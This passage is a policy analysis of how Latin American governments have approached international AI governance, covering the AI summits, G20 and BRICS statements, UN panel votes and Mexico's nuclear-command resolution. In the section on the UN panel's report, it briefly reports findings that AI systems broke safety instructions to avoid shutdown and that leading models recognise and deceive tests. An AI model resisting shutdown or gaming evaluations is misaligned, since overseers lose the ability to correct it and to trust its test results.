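Brazil signed at Bletchley Park but not in Seoul, though there is little evidence that this was a retreat from the earlier agreement. Brazil was presumably invited, since the organisers used the same invitation list for both summits, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. China and Ireland also signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul, and Ireland can hardly have objected in principle, since the European Union signed. The UK government's official list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), does not settle whether Brazil attended, because it includes no Latin American governments among its 20, even though Chile and Mexico signed the ministers' text.

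No Latin American country joined the separate leaders' declaration in Seoul, in which ten countries and the EU supported creating and expanding AI safety institutes.

### Safety drops out in Paris and New Delhi

The statement of the Paris AI Action Summit (2025) sets out six priorities: wider access to AI to reduce digital divides, trustworthy AI, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international governance. Participants from more than 100 countries attended the summit. An early official list of signatories has 58 countries, including Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Uruguay, but not yet Colombia.

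On safety, the signatories mostly referred to earlier summits, praising Bletchley Park and Seoul for advancing cooperation and noting the voluntary commitments made there. The only risks they promised to keep addressing were those that AI poses "to information integrity", which in practice means disinformation and fakes. They did not mention the thresholds for severe risk, although ministers had hoped to consider proposals for them in Paris.

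Chile and Mexico signed both texts, nine months apart. This looks like indifference, if the test is whether a country joins in when others raise a subject and then lets it drop. Their negotiators may have argued for the thresholds in private and lost, but neither country made them a condition of signing.

The subject had disappeared by the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (2026), whose declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". Its seven themes include skills, science, energy efficiency, economic growth and access to AI resources. The closest it comes to discussing safety is a paragraph headed "Secure and Trusted AI", in which the signatories recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that enable innovation. India's working group on the subject was called "safe and trusted AI", according to the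 Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*.

Everything in the declaration is voluntary, a word that occurs ten times. The signatories took note of a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses, a network of scientific institutions and several sets of principles. The most practical item for safety is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared stock of tools, benchmarks and good practice. A ministry without its own engineers could, for example, use one of its tests to check a chatbot's answers before a public launch. But the ministry would learn little about severe risk unless the test was designed to measure it, and no developer has to run it.

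The Indian foreign ministry's list includes 13 of the region's 33 states. The table shows every country in the region that is on the official list for at least one summit, plus Argentina, which is on none.

| Country | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 (early list) | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | No | No | No | No |
| Bolivia | No | No | No | Yes |
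| Brazil | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chile | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colombia | No | No | No | Yes |
| Costa Rica | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cuba | No | No | No | Yes |
| Guatemala | No | No | No | Yes |
| Guyana | No | No | No | Yes |
| Mexico | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paraguay | No | No | No | Yes |
| Peru | No | No | No | Yes |
| Suriname | No | No | No | Yes |
| Trinidad and Tobago | No | No | No | Yes |
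| Uruguay | No | No | Yes | No |
| **Signatories from the region** | 2 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| **Wording on severe risk** | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "severe risks" from weapons and loss of oversight | None | None |
| **Uses of "risk" or "risks"** | 18 | 22 | 1 | 0 |

Chile is the only country in the region on all four lists. Only Brazil, Chile and Mexico have signed a summit text about severe risk. Ten of the 13 governments that signed in New Delhi had not signed such a text, and we can't infer from their New Delhi signatures whether they would have signed the Seoul text if offered it.

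The summits came closer to the region's framing, though mainly because they gave less attention to safety. They had addressed development from the start. At Bletchley Park, governments welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity and narrow the development gap, and "inclusivity" was one of the three main parts of the Seoul statement. The New Delhi declaration, from the first summit in a developing country, does not use the phrase "developing countries".

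The New Delhi text matches the region's priorities on access and skills, but includes little else that Latin American ministers usually ask for. *AI Impact Summit* (2026), an assessment by the Latin American digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales, criticises the absence of human rights, which ministers had placed near the centre of the Montevideo texts.

### Why Argentina and Uruguay are missing

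A government's absence from the New Delhi Declaration is weak evidence that it refused to sign. Twenty states in the region did not sign, including the Dominican Republic, which hosted a regional AI ethics summit four months later. The declaration also stayed open for signature after the summit, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Costa Rica and Guatemala joined in the days that followed. Some governments were evidently just slow, though those still missing also had time to sign if they wanted to.

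Uruguay did not sign in New Delhi, but this looks accidental, or at least not hostile. Alberto Guani, its ambassador in India, wrote in India Empire's *Thoughts on India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) that the country "was honoured to participate". Uruguay had signed in Paris and hosted the Montevideo summit, and nothing in the New Delhi text would have been hard for it to accept. It does not seem to have explained why it didn't sign.

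Argentina is harder to judge. The Morung Express' *Argentina congratulates India on AI summit, sees scope for cooperation* (2026) quotes its ambassador, Mariano Caucino, congratulating India on the event, but he spoke on 17 February, before the summit concluded its declaration. New Kerala's *Argentina Seeks AI Alliance With India, Cites Talent as Key Opportunity* reports that Argentine provincial officials at the summit called for global ethical agreements on AI, but these officials do not make the country's foreign policy.

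Argentina has openly refused other AI texts, so it may have deliberately refused to sign the New Delhi declaration too. Yet even a government that dislikes global rules could easily have signed it. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that the United States endorsed the declaration after staying out of the Paris statement. It did so even though White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that his government "totally" rejects global governance of AI. Without a public statement from Buenos Aires, the reason for Argentina's absence remains unclear.

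Paraguay did sign, nine months before it dissociated itself from the Ibero-American text in Madrid. Its government can therefore accept some multilateral AI declarations, at least when they are voluntary and leave all decisions to each country.

### Did the region move the summits?

Latin American delegations gained from the change of agenda, but the summit hosts had most of the influence over it. Britain chose to hold a summit on safety, France chose one on "action", with India as co-chair, and India then organised its own around "impact". India chaired all seven working groups that prepared the New Delhi summit, each with foreign co-chairs.

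*AI Action Summit*, by TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital rights organisation that attended the Paris summit, describes Latin America as "largely absent". Chile, Brazil and Costa Rica sent delegations but had minimal effect on the agenda. TEDIC found that safety had become a lower priority for reasons other than the region's influence. European leaders wanted investment and simpler regulation, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, argued that countries would win the AI race by building, not by worrying about safety.

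However, each wider round of invitations brought in more governments that had no frontier developers and urgently needed connectivity and training, and hosts who want many signatures have to offer such governments something. Brazil had also spent 2024 promoting AI for development at the G20, and the Paris signatories listed the G20 among the initiatives they were building on. But they also listed the G7, the OECD, UNESCO and the African Union's AI strategy, so Brazil's share of the credit is probably small.

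President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva went to the New Delhi summit to argue for digital sovereignty and for AI governance led by the United Nations. Dias (2026) pointed out in *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* that the final text mentions neither the UN nor multilateralism, meaning decisions taken by states together through common institutions. It refers instead to "multistakeholder engagement", in which companies and civil society also have a seat. Derechos Digitales read the text more favorably and welcomed its references to multilateral processes and national sovereignty. The text does include the phrase "while respecting national sovereignty", but "multilateral processes" is a generous reading of "existing international and other initiatives".

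India had good reason not to give Brazil what it wanted. During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on AI and semiconductor supply chains that does not include Brazil. The United States would probably not have signed a declaration that put the UN in charge. Rafael Zanatta, who directs the civil-society group Data Privacy Brasil and attended the summit, told Dias that India's industrial policy was closely aligned with what the United States wants.

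James Görgen wrote in the CircleID commentary *AI* that Lula was reluctant to sign because the text lacked references to the UN, and that Brazil endorsed it only at the last minute. Görgen gave no source, and Dias repeats the claim on his authority, so it rests on one writer's account. If he is right, Brazil nearly refused to sign a summit text because of a disagreement about which institution should govern AI. Brazil's public statements show no objection to the loss of the language on catastrophic harm that it had accepted in 2023.

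Lula's speech was similar. He warned that when few control the algorithms, "it is not innovation, but domination", a phrase the Brazilian government (2026) used as a headline. The dangers he listed were hate speech, disinformation, child pornography and femicide, according to ANBA's *Brazil's Lula calls for UN-led AI governance*. These are grave harms, and all of them come from how people use AI systems.

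Brazil had more success with India bilaterally. The two governments signed a digital partnership covering public digital infrastructure and AI development, with more discussion of large language models. Lula also met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and spoke about attracting investment in data centres. On the same trip, he attacked the concentration of power in large technology companies.

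The next summit will be in Geneva in 2027 (Free Malaysia Today, *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI*, 2026). The Swiss hosts may be more open to binding commitments. Sequera Buzarquis, in *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), noted that Switzerland had shown interest in advancing the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. That could put rights back on the agenda, which would please many Latin American delegations, without reviving the thresholds discussed in Seoul.

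### Brazil's G20 declaration in Maceió

Brazil had more control over the agenda when it held the chair. The digital economy ministers of the G20 (2024), whose members include Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, met in Maceió, Brazil, on 13 September 2024. The title of their section on AI, "Artificial intelligence for inclusive sustainable development and inequality reduction", clearly expresses the development and inclusion framing.

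The ministers noted "with concern" that AI might widen digital divides within and between countries. To prevent this, they called for training, joint research, knowledge sharing and voluntary technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". They wanted developing countries to have data, computing power and open-source tools. Brazil's contributions included a toolkit, made with UNESCO's support, that helps governments assess their readiness for AI, and a study of how G20 members use AI in public services.

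Brazil's other main contribution was on information integrity, meaning that people can get reliable, accurate and diverse information in time to use it. Five paragraphs of the Maceió declaration cover this. Ministers agreed that AI which personalises, moderates or generates content should be "ethical, transparent, auditable and accountable", with human oversight. They also thought that technical ways of showing where content came from might help people spot fakes. For instance, an image generator could attach a hidden mark to each picture, which a newspaper could check before printing it. Developers would have to take the first step, so the declaration went a little further towards rules on models than the region's ethics roadmaps did, although its purpose was still to protect public debate.

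The British government's copy of the declaration, which skips paragraph 20, contains nothing on frontier models or catastrophic harm. The ministers promised to "mitigate risks" and to take "risk-based" approaches, but left both terms general. The G20 works by consensus, so Brazil, as chair, could not have added a passage on severe risk on its own. But most member countries had already accepted such wording. Fifteen of the 19, including Brazil, had signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Mexico had signed in Seoul. Brazil apparently preferred to focus on inequality and disinformation.

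The ministers' text from Maceió refers to AI applied in a "transparent, ethical, responsible and reliable manner" and records no dissent from Argentina. Two months later, when the heads of the G20's parliaments met in Brazil, Argentina alone refused to sign a statement calling for transparent and ethical regulation of AI, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina refuses to sign G20 statement on regulation of Artificial Intelligence*.

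### The BRICS statement and general intelligence

BRICS is a group of 11 large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Its leaders adopted a separate statement on AI at their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. Bolivia and Cuba, which are partners, not full members, also endorsed it, according to *Following historic agreements reached during the 17th Summit* (D'Auria, 2025), an article for Brazil's BRICS presidency.

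The BRICS leaders wanted to put the UN at the centre of global AI governance and to avoid fragmented and duplicated efforts "at all costs". They did not name the AI summit series, but the criticism probably applies to it. They defended each country's right to set its own rules, and called for fair access to technology, protection of workers, open-source development and payment for the use of copyrighted work. Their guidelines do not cover military AI.

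Parts of the statement do concern the models themselves. The leaders wanted transparency about what goes into AI models and what comes out of them, mainly to protect intellectual property and privacy. They also wanted designers to build systems in ways that help detect and prevent misuse such as fraud and computer attacks. A developer could do this by watching for customers who use its model to write malicious code. The leaders also mentioned "both immediate and long-term risks", but did not describe the long-term ones, and left each country to address them according to its own policies and security concerns.

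The leaders supported open-source development partly on safety grounds, because outsiders can inspect and audit an open model. They also wanted more open foundation models (general-purpose models that others adapt) so that poorer countries could build on them. But a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards, which makes misuse much harder to detect and prevent. The statement does not address this conflict.

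The most unusual passage is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people across most intellectual work. None of the four summit declarations mentions AGI. Under the heading "A Prudent Approach is Needed Towards AGI", the leaders asked for ethical research and responsible deployment, and hoped that AGI would speed up growth in developing economies. They warned that if only a few actors controlled it, inequality could grow and everyone else could come to rely on those few for technology.

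This treats advanced AI entirely as a matter of development and inclusion, and it leads to a different remedy from the one in Seoul. If the danger is concentration, governments should help more countries and companies obtain the technology. But spreading a model widely before anyone has tested it could increase the risk that it escapes human oversight or helps someone make a biological weapon. A government that believes in both dangers, as Brazil appears to, judging by its signatures from 2023 and 2025, needs a policy on which models to share and after what tests. The BRICS leaders called for "ultimate authority and oversight from humans" but did not discuss such a policy.

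The emphasis on concentration very likely came from Brazil. In its concept note for the BRICS presidency, Brazil had already argued that a few companies or countries should not control the development of AI, according to Patrick in *Brics summit to tackle AI governance, global health and financial reform*. The emphasis also suited the other members, several of which want to depend less on American technology. It is harder to tell who was responsible for the omissions, since any of the 11 governments could have kept a subject out.

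*Artificial Intelligence in Focus* (Rodrigues, Pigatto and Nóvoa, 2025), a paper from Brazilian civil society, compares the BRICS statement with one issued at about the same time by the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 42 governments concerned with rights on the internet. It finds that BRICS gave priority to digital sovereignty and its members' political and economic strength, while the coalition put human rights at the centre and named tools such as risk assessments and due diligence. It also criticises BRICS for being vague about how the UN should do the work it was being given.

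As a starting point, the leaders pledged to seek a common position and to help put into operation the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, both then still under negotiation in New York.

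## The votes on the UN scientific panel and global dialogue

Those negotiations ended seven weeks later, on 26 August 2025, when the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325. The resolution created a panel of 40 experts on AI and a yearly global dialogue on how to govern the technology. Latin American diplomats did much of the work. Costa Rica led the negotiations with Spain, and El Salvador co-chaired the first dialogue with Estonia. In 2026 Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that usually negotiates at the UN together with China.

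In February 2026, Paraguay was the only country to join the United States in voting against the appointment of the panel's members. It is less clear how many supporters wanted the UN to address frontier models and how many mainly wanted a say in a field that a few countries dominate.

### What the panel and the dialogue can do

An advisory body to the UN Secretary-General had proposed the panel because international discussions of AI needed a scientific basis, according to Minkara (2026). The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out how the panel works. The Secretary-General publishes an open call and then recommends 40 candidates, taking account of expertise, geography and gender, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. Candidates must disclose any interests that might affect their independence, and no more than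 two members may share a nationality or affiliation. Members serve in a personal capacity, so the governments that nominate them have no right to instruct them. The UN chose the first panel from more than 2,600 candidates, the Inquirer reported.

The panel's members assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They publish a summary report every year and can add briefs on particular themes. Their reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They could write, for example, that a certain kind of model helps beginners attack computer networks and that developers' safeguards often fail, but they could not recommend that governments license such models. They have no power to test a model, demand documents from its developer or set rules. Military AI is outside their mandate, and governments discuss it in other forums.

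The dialogue cannot set rules either. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society meet for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York, and the co-chairs write a summary. The resolution does not mention frontier models. It names "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI as one of seven topics, along with capacity gaps, human rights and open-source software, but governments placed all seven under the two aims of helping achieve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and closing digital divides.

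Costa Rica and Spain had to find wording that suited two large blocs. The EU gave priority to the panel's scientific independence and to a role for groups outside government, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iraq, which spoke for the Group of 77 that year, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" while keeping its core priorities of capacity-building and meaningful participation. The Assembly adopted the text by consensus, so neither Paraguay nor the United States forced a vote at that stage.

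### How the region voted in February 2026

The Assembly could have appointed the panel's members by consensus too, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on 12 February 2026. Its representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States also complained that the selection had not been transparent. Mexico's representative disagreed, praising the care taken in the selection and the balance of the list.

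The result was 117 votes in favour and 2 against, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 UN members did not vote.

Of the 33 UN members in Latin America and the Caribbean, only Paraguay voted against the list and none abstained, so the other 32 either voted yes or did not vote. The UN's account of the meeting names only the states that voted no or abstained, so it does not show how those 32 divided. If they voted yes at the same rate as states elsewhere that neither opposed the list nor abstained, about 20 voted yes and 12 did not vote, but this is only a rough estimate.

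Uruguay, Mexico, El Salvador and Costa Rica probably voted yes, since their representatives welcomed the panel or regretted the vote (Spain's representative spoke for Costa Rica). These statements do not prove how the countries voted, however. Ukraine joined an EU statement welcoming the panel but abstained because it objected to the Russian expert.

Failing to vote is even weaker evidence, because a small delegation may have been in another meeting, and a country that falls two years behind on its UN dues loses its vote. At the same session, the Assembly noted that Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to bring its arrears below that limit.

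Argentina's position is therefore uncertain. It has refused other AI texts, but here it either supported the list or did not vote, unlike Paraguay, which openly opposed it.

The vote also reveals little about governments' views on safety, because they were deciding only whether to appoint 40 named people. A delegate worried about loss of control had as much reason to vote yes as one who wanted cheaper computing power. A statement by the Group of 77 does not necessarily represent every member's view. Speaking for the group, Uruguay regretted that a vote was being held, and Paraguay, a founding member of the group, then voted no.

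### What the panel reported

Four of the panel's 40 members come from the region: Loreto Bravo of Chile, Carlos Coello Coello of Mexico, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis. The region's 10% share of the seats is slightly larger than its share of the world's population but smaller than its 17% share of UN member states.

The panel's first findings came out in July, days before the Geneva dialogue, in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel warned that the gap between AI capabilities and methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". One danger is that advanced models may allow people with little skill to do harm in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology.

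The other danger is loss of control. The panel found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. In the laboratory, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. This is a serious problem for any government that plans to rely on tests before release, because a model could behave well during the test and differently afterwards.

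The panel also gave the region's governments plenty of evidence for their usual concerns. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. AI works less well in many languages, and access to a tool brings little benefit without skills, data and institutions. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. That last finding connects the two framings, since a country without skilled people cannot check whether a model is safe.

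People with very different views broadly agree on these conclusions. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called them "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the opening session in Geneva.

The members divided the work among seven groups. Bravo presented the economics findings and stressed that gains from AI depend on who can adopt it and who captures the value. Judging by whom the other presenters thanked, Coello Coello worked on AI science, Ottley on uses such as health and farming, and Ludermir on human rights and democracy. None of the four seems to have been in the security group, which covered loss of control. But Coello Coello's group reported that advanced systems can deceive their testers and that safety checks still depend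 on developers' goodwill.

### What the region's governments asked for

Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres put safety first among his four priorities. He called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate risks, which made it easy for any minister who wanted to discuss frontier models to do so.

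Uruguay had already presented the developing countries' views at preparatory meetings. In April, the Group of 77 (2026) commented on the draft agenda, and in May it set out its position on AI's effects and on unequal access (Group of 77, 2026). In July, it addressed the dialogue itself (Group of 77, 2026). Four governments from the region also spoke on their own behalf in the government sessions.

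| Statement in 2026 | A say in decisions | Capacity | Finance | Limits on models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of 77, April | Yes, with travel support | Yes | Yes, including a Global Fund on AI | None |
| Group of 77, May | Yes | Yes | Yes | Safeguards that go beyond voluntary ones |
| Group of 77, July | Yes | Yes | Yes, from voluntary sources | General principles only |
| El Salvador, July | Not explicitly | Yes | No | None, but human judgment in decisions on rights |
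| Costa Rica, July | Yes, on standards | Yes | Indirectly, through shared capacity | None |
| Guatemala, July | Yes, on standards | Yes | Yes | None |
| Chile, July | Yes | Yes, mainly education | No | None, but testing under common rules |

The May statement comes closest to a demand for limits. The group argued that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks". This is stronger than anything in the New Delhi Declaration, which is voluntary throughout, and it conflicts with the American position. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* reports that the US representative in Geneva described voluntary cooperation with industry as the only approach to AI security that is agile enough.

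But the group does not seem to have used "systemic risks" in the EU's sense. It went on to ask for safeguards against "discrimination, bias, exclusion and other potential harms", a list that could cover risks from frontier models only under "other potential harms". The group may also find it hard to agree on strict duties for developers, because it speaks together with China, where several leading developers are based.

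Some of its other requests could make such duties harder to adopt. The group wants better access to foundation models and is wary of measures that restrict the flow of technology. If tests showed that a new open model could help someone make a pathogen, a safety rule might delay its release or limit who could download it. Many developing countries would see this as another barrier. The group has not explained how it would tell a justified restriction from an unfair one.

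In July, the group drew selectively on the panel's report. Speaking for the group, Uruguay called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and told the meeting that the findings confirmed many of developing countries' concerns, citing the concentration of computing power and the uneven capacity to govern AI. The statement did not mention catastrophic outcomes or loss of control.

The region's own speakers did not take up those warnings either. Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes, wanted countries to be able to assess risks and influence international standards, but her main complaint was that the region receives about 1% of global AI investment. Spain had negotiated the resolution with Costa Rica a year earlier, but its minister, Óscar López, made a quite different point when he spoke next. He concluded from the panel's work that cyber, biological and other security risks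 were multiplying, and he called for independent evaluation.

Guatemala's representative argued that "discussing risks and standards is not enough" without connectivity, public data and stronger institutions. He also wanted AI to include indigenous languages. El Salvador's vice-president, Félix Ulloa, promoted his country's AI law and new AI agency, and noted that it had recently joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain pact. El Salvador has evidently moved closer to the United States despite co-chairing a UN process that the American government dislikes.

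Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, wanted governance "not born out of fear but out of knowledge". Her emphasis differed from that of the Seoul statement, in which Chile had accepted detailed language on severe risks two years earlier. She proposed a network of sandboxes for testing AI under rules shared by several countries. Such a network could one day be used to examine dangerous capabilities, but she presented it as a way to make experiments easier.

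Speakers for individual countries had only three minutes (five for leaders and their deputies), so leaving out a subject does not prove that a government rejects it. Brazil, Mexico, Argentina and Paraguay did not speak in the government sessions, but this means very little because the organisers ran out of time and invited countries to send written statements.

Still, a short speech shows a government's priorities, and other developing countries raised the subject in theirs. The prime minister of Eswatini, in southern Africa, said that AI systems should not determine their own growth outside human authority, and called for enforceable national and international rules. Bahrain announced exploratory work on a global AI treaty to address risks. Limited resources alone therefore cannot explain why the Latin American speakers left the subject out.

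### Does evidence have to come first?

A sceptic could conclude that the region's governments support the UN process because it includes them, and would support it just as much if the panel never studied severe risk. The Group of 77's measure of success fits this view. The group will judge the dialogue by whether more developing countries gain access to knowledge, infrastructure, finance, technology and partnerships, all of which could happen without any developer changing how it tests a model.

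Some countries outside Latin America share this preference. In Geneva, Lesotho's deputy prime minister listed capacity-building first among four priorities, according to the UN transcript of the opening session. The next day, Indonesia's communications minister said her country's principle was "capacity before compliance".

A good reply to the sceptic is that governments need shared evidence before they can agree on rules. The Seoul ministers wanted to define the point at which a model's risks become severe. An official in Montevideo or Guatemala City can hardly judge a proposed threshold when most of the relevant test results come from the developers or from a few rich countries' institutes. A report by 40 independent experts gives that official evidence to rely on, and is harder to dismiss as an attempt by rich countries to keep the technology for themselves. On this view, Costa Rica did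 more for safety by helping to create the panel than it would have by signing another declaration.

However, waiting for evidence can become an excuse for doing nothing. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which proof of a danger may arrive too late for governments to act on it. Guterres told governments "do not wait" when he launched the report, according to UN News (2026). Brazil, Chile and Mexico had already accepted in 2023 and 2024 that frontier models could cause severe harm. The need for evidence was a good reason to support the panel in February, but it does not explain why the region's speakers passed over its main warnings in July.

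They will have a better opportunity at the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on priority areas for international AI governance. The results will feed into a wider review of UN digital policy in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue. A Latin American delegation could propose outside testing of frontier models as one of those priorities and cite the panel in support. The civil-society groups whose position Globethics coordinated already want the power to request an independent review of AI systems that pose serious risks.

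A delegation could do this and keep its development aims. Guterres plans to recommend a Global Fund for AI that would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. The region's governments could ask that the fund also pay to train and employ people who can test models.

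## Mexico's resolution on AI in nuclear command, and the campaign on autonomous weapons

The best evidence against the claim that Latin America ignores catastrophic risk is its diplomacy on military AI. The subject lies outside the mandate of the UN's scientific panel, but Latin American diplomats have spoken openly of catastrophe in the forums that deal with it. Mexico proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons, and the Assembly adopted it in December 2025. Costa Rica, Brazil and other governments have also campaigned for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select targets and use force against them without human intervention.

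### How AI could enter nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications covers everything between the first sign of an attack and the launch of a weapon. It includes the satellites and radars that detect missiles, the staff who interpret the data, the links to the head of government, and the procedures for sending and checking an order.

In the extreme case, an AI system could order a launch by itself, but AI could also enter this chain at several points without making the final decision. One program might classify a flash on a satellite image as a missile or a forest fire. Another might combine that result with radar data and intelligence reports in a summary for commanders, or rank the possible responses. A president with a few minutes to decide would still be formally in charge, but would depend almost entirely on what the software had selected.

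Some nuclear command systems may already use AI. Mozambique told the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, that decision-support algorithms "now permeate early-warning and command systems", according to *We Can Build Bunkers for the "Balance of Terror"* (Acheson, 2025), an editorial for a disarmament campaign group. Nuclear-armed states keep the details secret, so outsiders can't easily check this. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that many experts, including former military officials, fear that false or corrupted data could "poison" these systems and lead to a hasty launch.

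Governments named several such failures in the preamble to resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025):

- AI-driven decision-making could reduce human control, distort the information that leaders rely on and leave them less time to respond.
- A system could malfunction, or an intruder could break into it or exploit it.
- Bias could affect the training data and the design of the algorithms. The governments mentioned automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's output over their own judgment.
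- A system could hallucinate, meaning that it produces something plausible but false, or otherwise mislead its users.

The governments warned that such failures could have "serious and catastrophic outcomes", such as the accidental, unintended or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. "Hallucination" is a term from generative AI, so the drafters were probably thinking of language models as well as older military software.

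On human control, the Seoul statement dealt with models that evade oversight. The nuclear resolution has a slightly different focus, more on people who hand over too much control to AI or too readily believe what they see on a screen. In either case, a person could be formally responsible without having real control.

### What the Assembly demanded

The resolution has four operative paragraphs. In the first, the Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications, including any parts that use AI, until states have eliminated all nuclear weapons.

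In the second paragraph, the Assembly urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that affirm this, explain how it works in practice, and state that AI systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asked these states to inform other governments of their measures, voluntarily and without prejudice to national security. In the third paragraph, it called for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and in the fourth it put the subject on its agenda for the following year.

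This demand is much more specific than anything in the regional AI declarations, because it sets out who must do what, to which system, and until when. But the Assembly cannot enforce it, and did not define "control and oversight" or provide for inspections. A government could interpret the demand as met if an officer presses a button after the software has done everything else. Acheson pointed out that the wording does not necessarily keep AI out of nuclear command altogether, but still urged all states to support the resolution as an important step.

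Several nuclear-armed states had already made similar promises, which the Assembly noted. In November 2024 China and the United States affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Assembly's demand also covers the warning systems and communications that shape that decision. France and Britain come close to that demand with their policy of keeping people involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions.

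France, Britain and the United States voted against the resolution anyway, so they were probably not objecting to human control itself. Klare connects the American vote to a general dislike of international rules on AI. In the same session, the United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, although it had voted for a similar one in 2024. Its delegation warned of "a global governance regime" that would centralise control over a critical technology.

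### How the region voted

Mexico submitted the draft on 16 October 2025 with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, according to the UN's library record of the draft, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Ten more countries joined later, and nine of the final 16 sponsors were Latin American or Caribbean.

The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Argentina was the only country in the region to vote against it.

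The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) records how the region's other governments voted in committee.

| Position in the First Committee, 31 October 2025 | Latin American and Caribbean states |
|---|---|
| In favour, and a sponsor (9) | Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Dominican Republic, El Salvador, Honduras, Mexico |
| In favour (18) | Antigua and Barbuda, Bahamas, Barbados, Belize, Cuba, Ecuador, Guatemala, Guyana, Haiti, Jamaica, Panama, Paraguay, Peru, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, Suriname, Trinidad and Tobago, Uruguay |
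| Against (1) | Argentina |
| Abstained (0) | None |
| No recorded vote (5) | Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Venezuela |

The committee also voted separately on the preamble paragraph about technical failures, which contains the word "catastrophic", and kept it by 94 votes to 8, with 47 abstentions. Of the region's 33 states, 26 voted to keep it and only Argentina voted against. Because the vote was on that paragraph alone, it is unusually direct evidence that Latin American governments will endorse a warning about catastrophe from AI.

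Many of these governments would probably have supported any reasonable text on nuclear risk, whether or not it was about AI, and voting yes required no sacrifice. But sponsoring a resolution takes more effort than voting for it, and several sponsors had to disagree with close partners. El Salvador, for example, joined an American-led technology pact within months of sponsoring a resolution that the United States opposed.

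Paraguay supported both the paragraph and the resolution. Less than four months later, it joined the United States in voting against the members of the UN scientific panel, which studies civilian AI. Its government evidently did not mind a warning about AI and nuclear weapons, even though it opposed the panel's appointment.

Argentina also sided with Israel and the United States that session on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) does not list Argentina among the countries that explained their votes on Mexico's text.

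No nuclear-armed state supported the resolution. Six opposed it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained in the committee, as did most NATO members. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, describes the resolution as a cautious step still limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The lack of support from nuclear-armed states is a serious weakness, because they are the ones that would have to change their behaviour.

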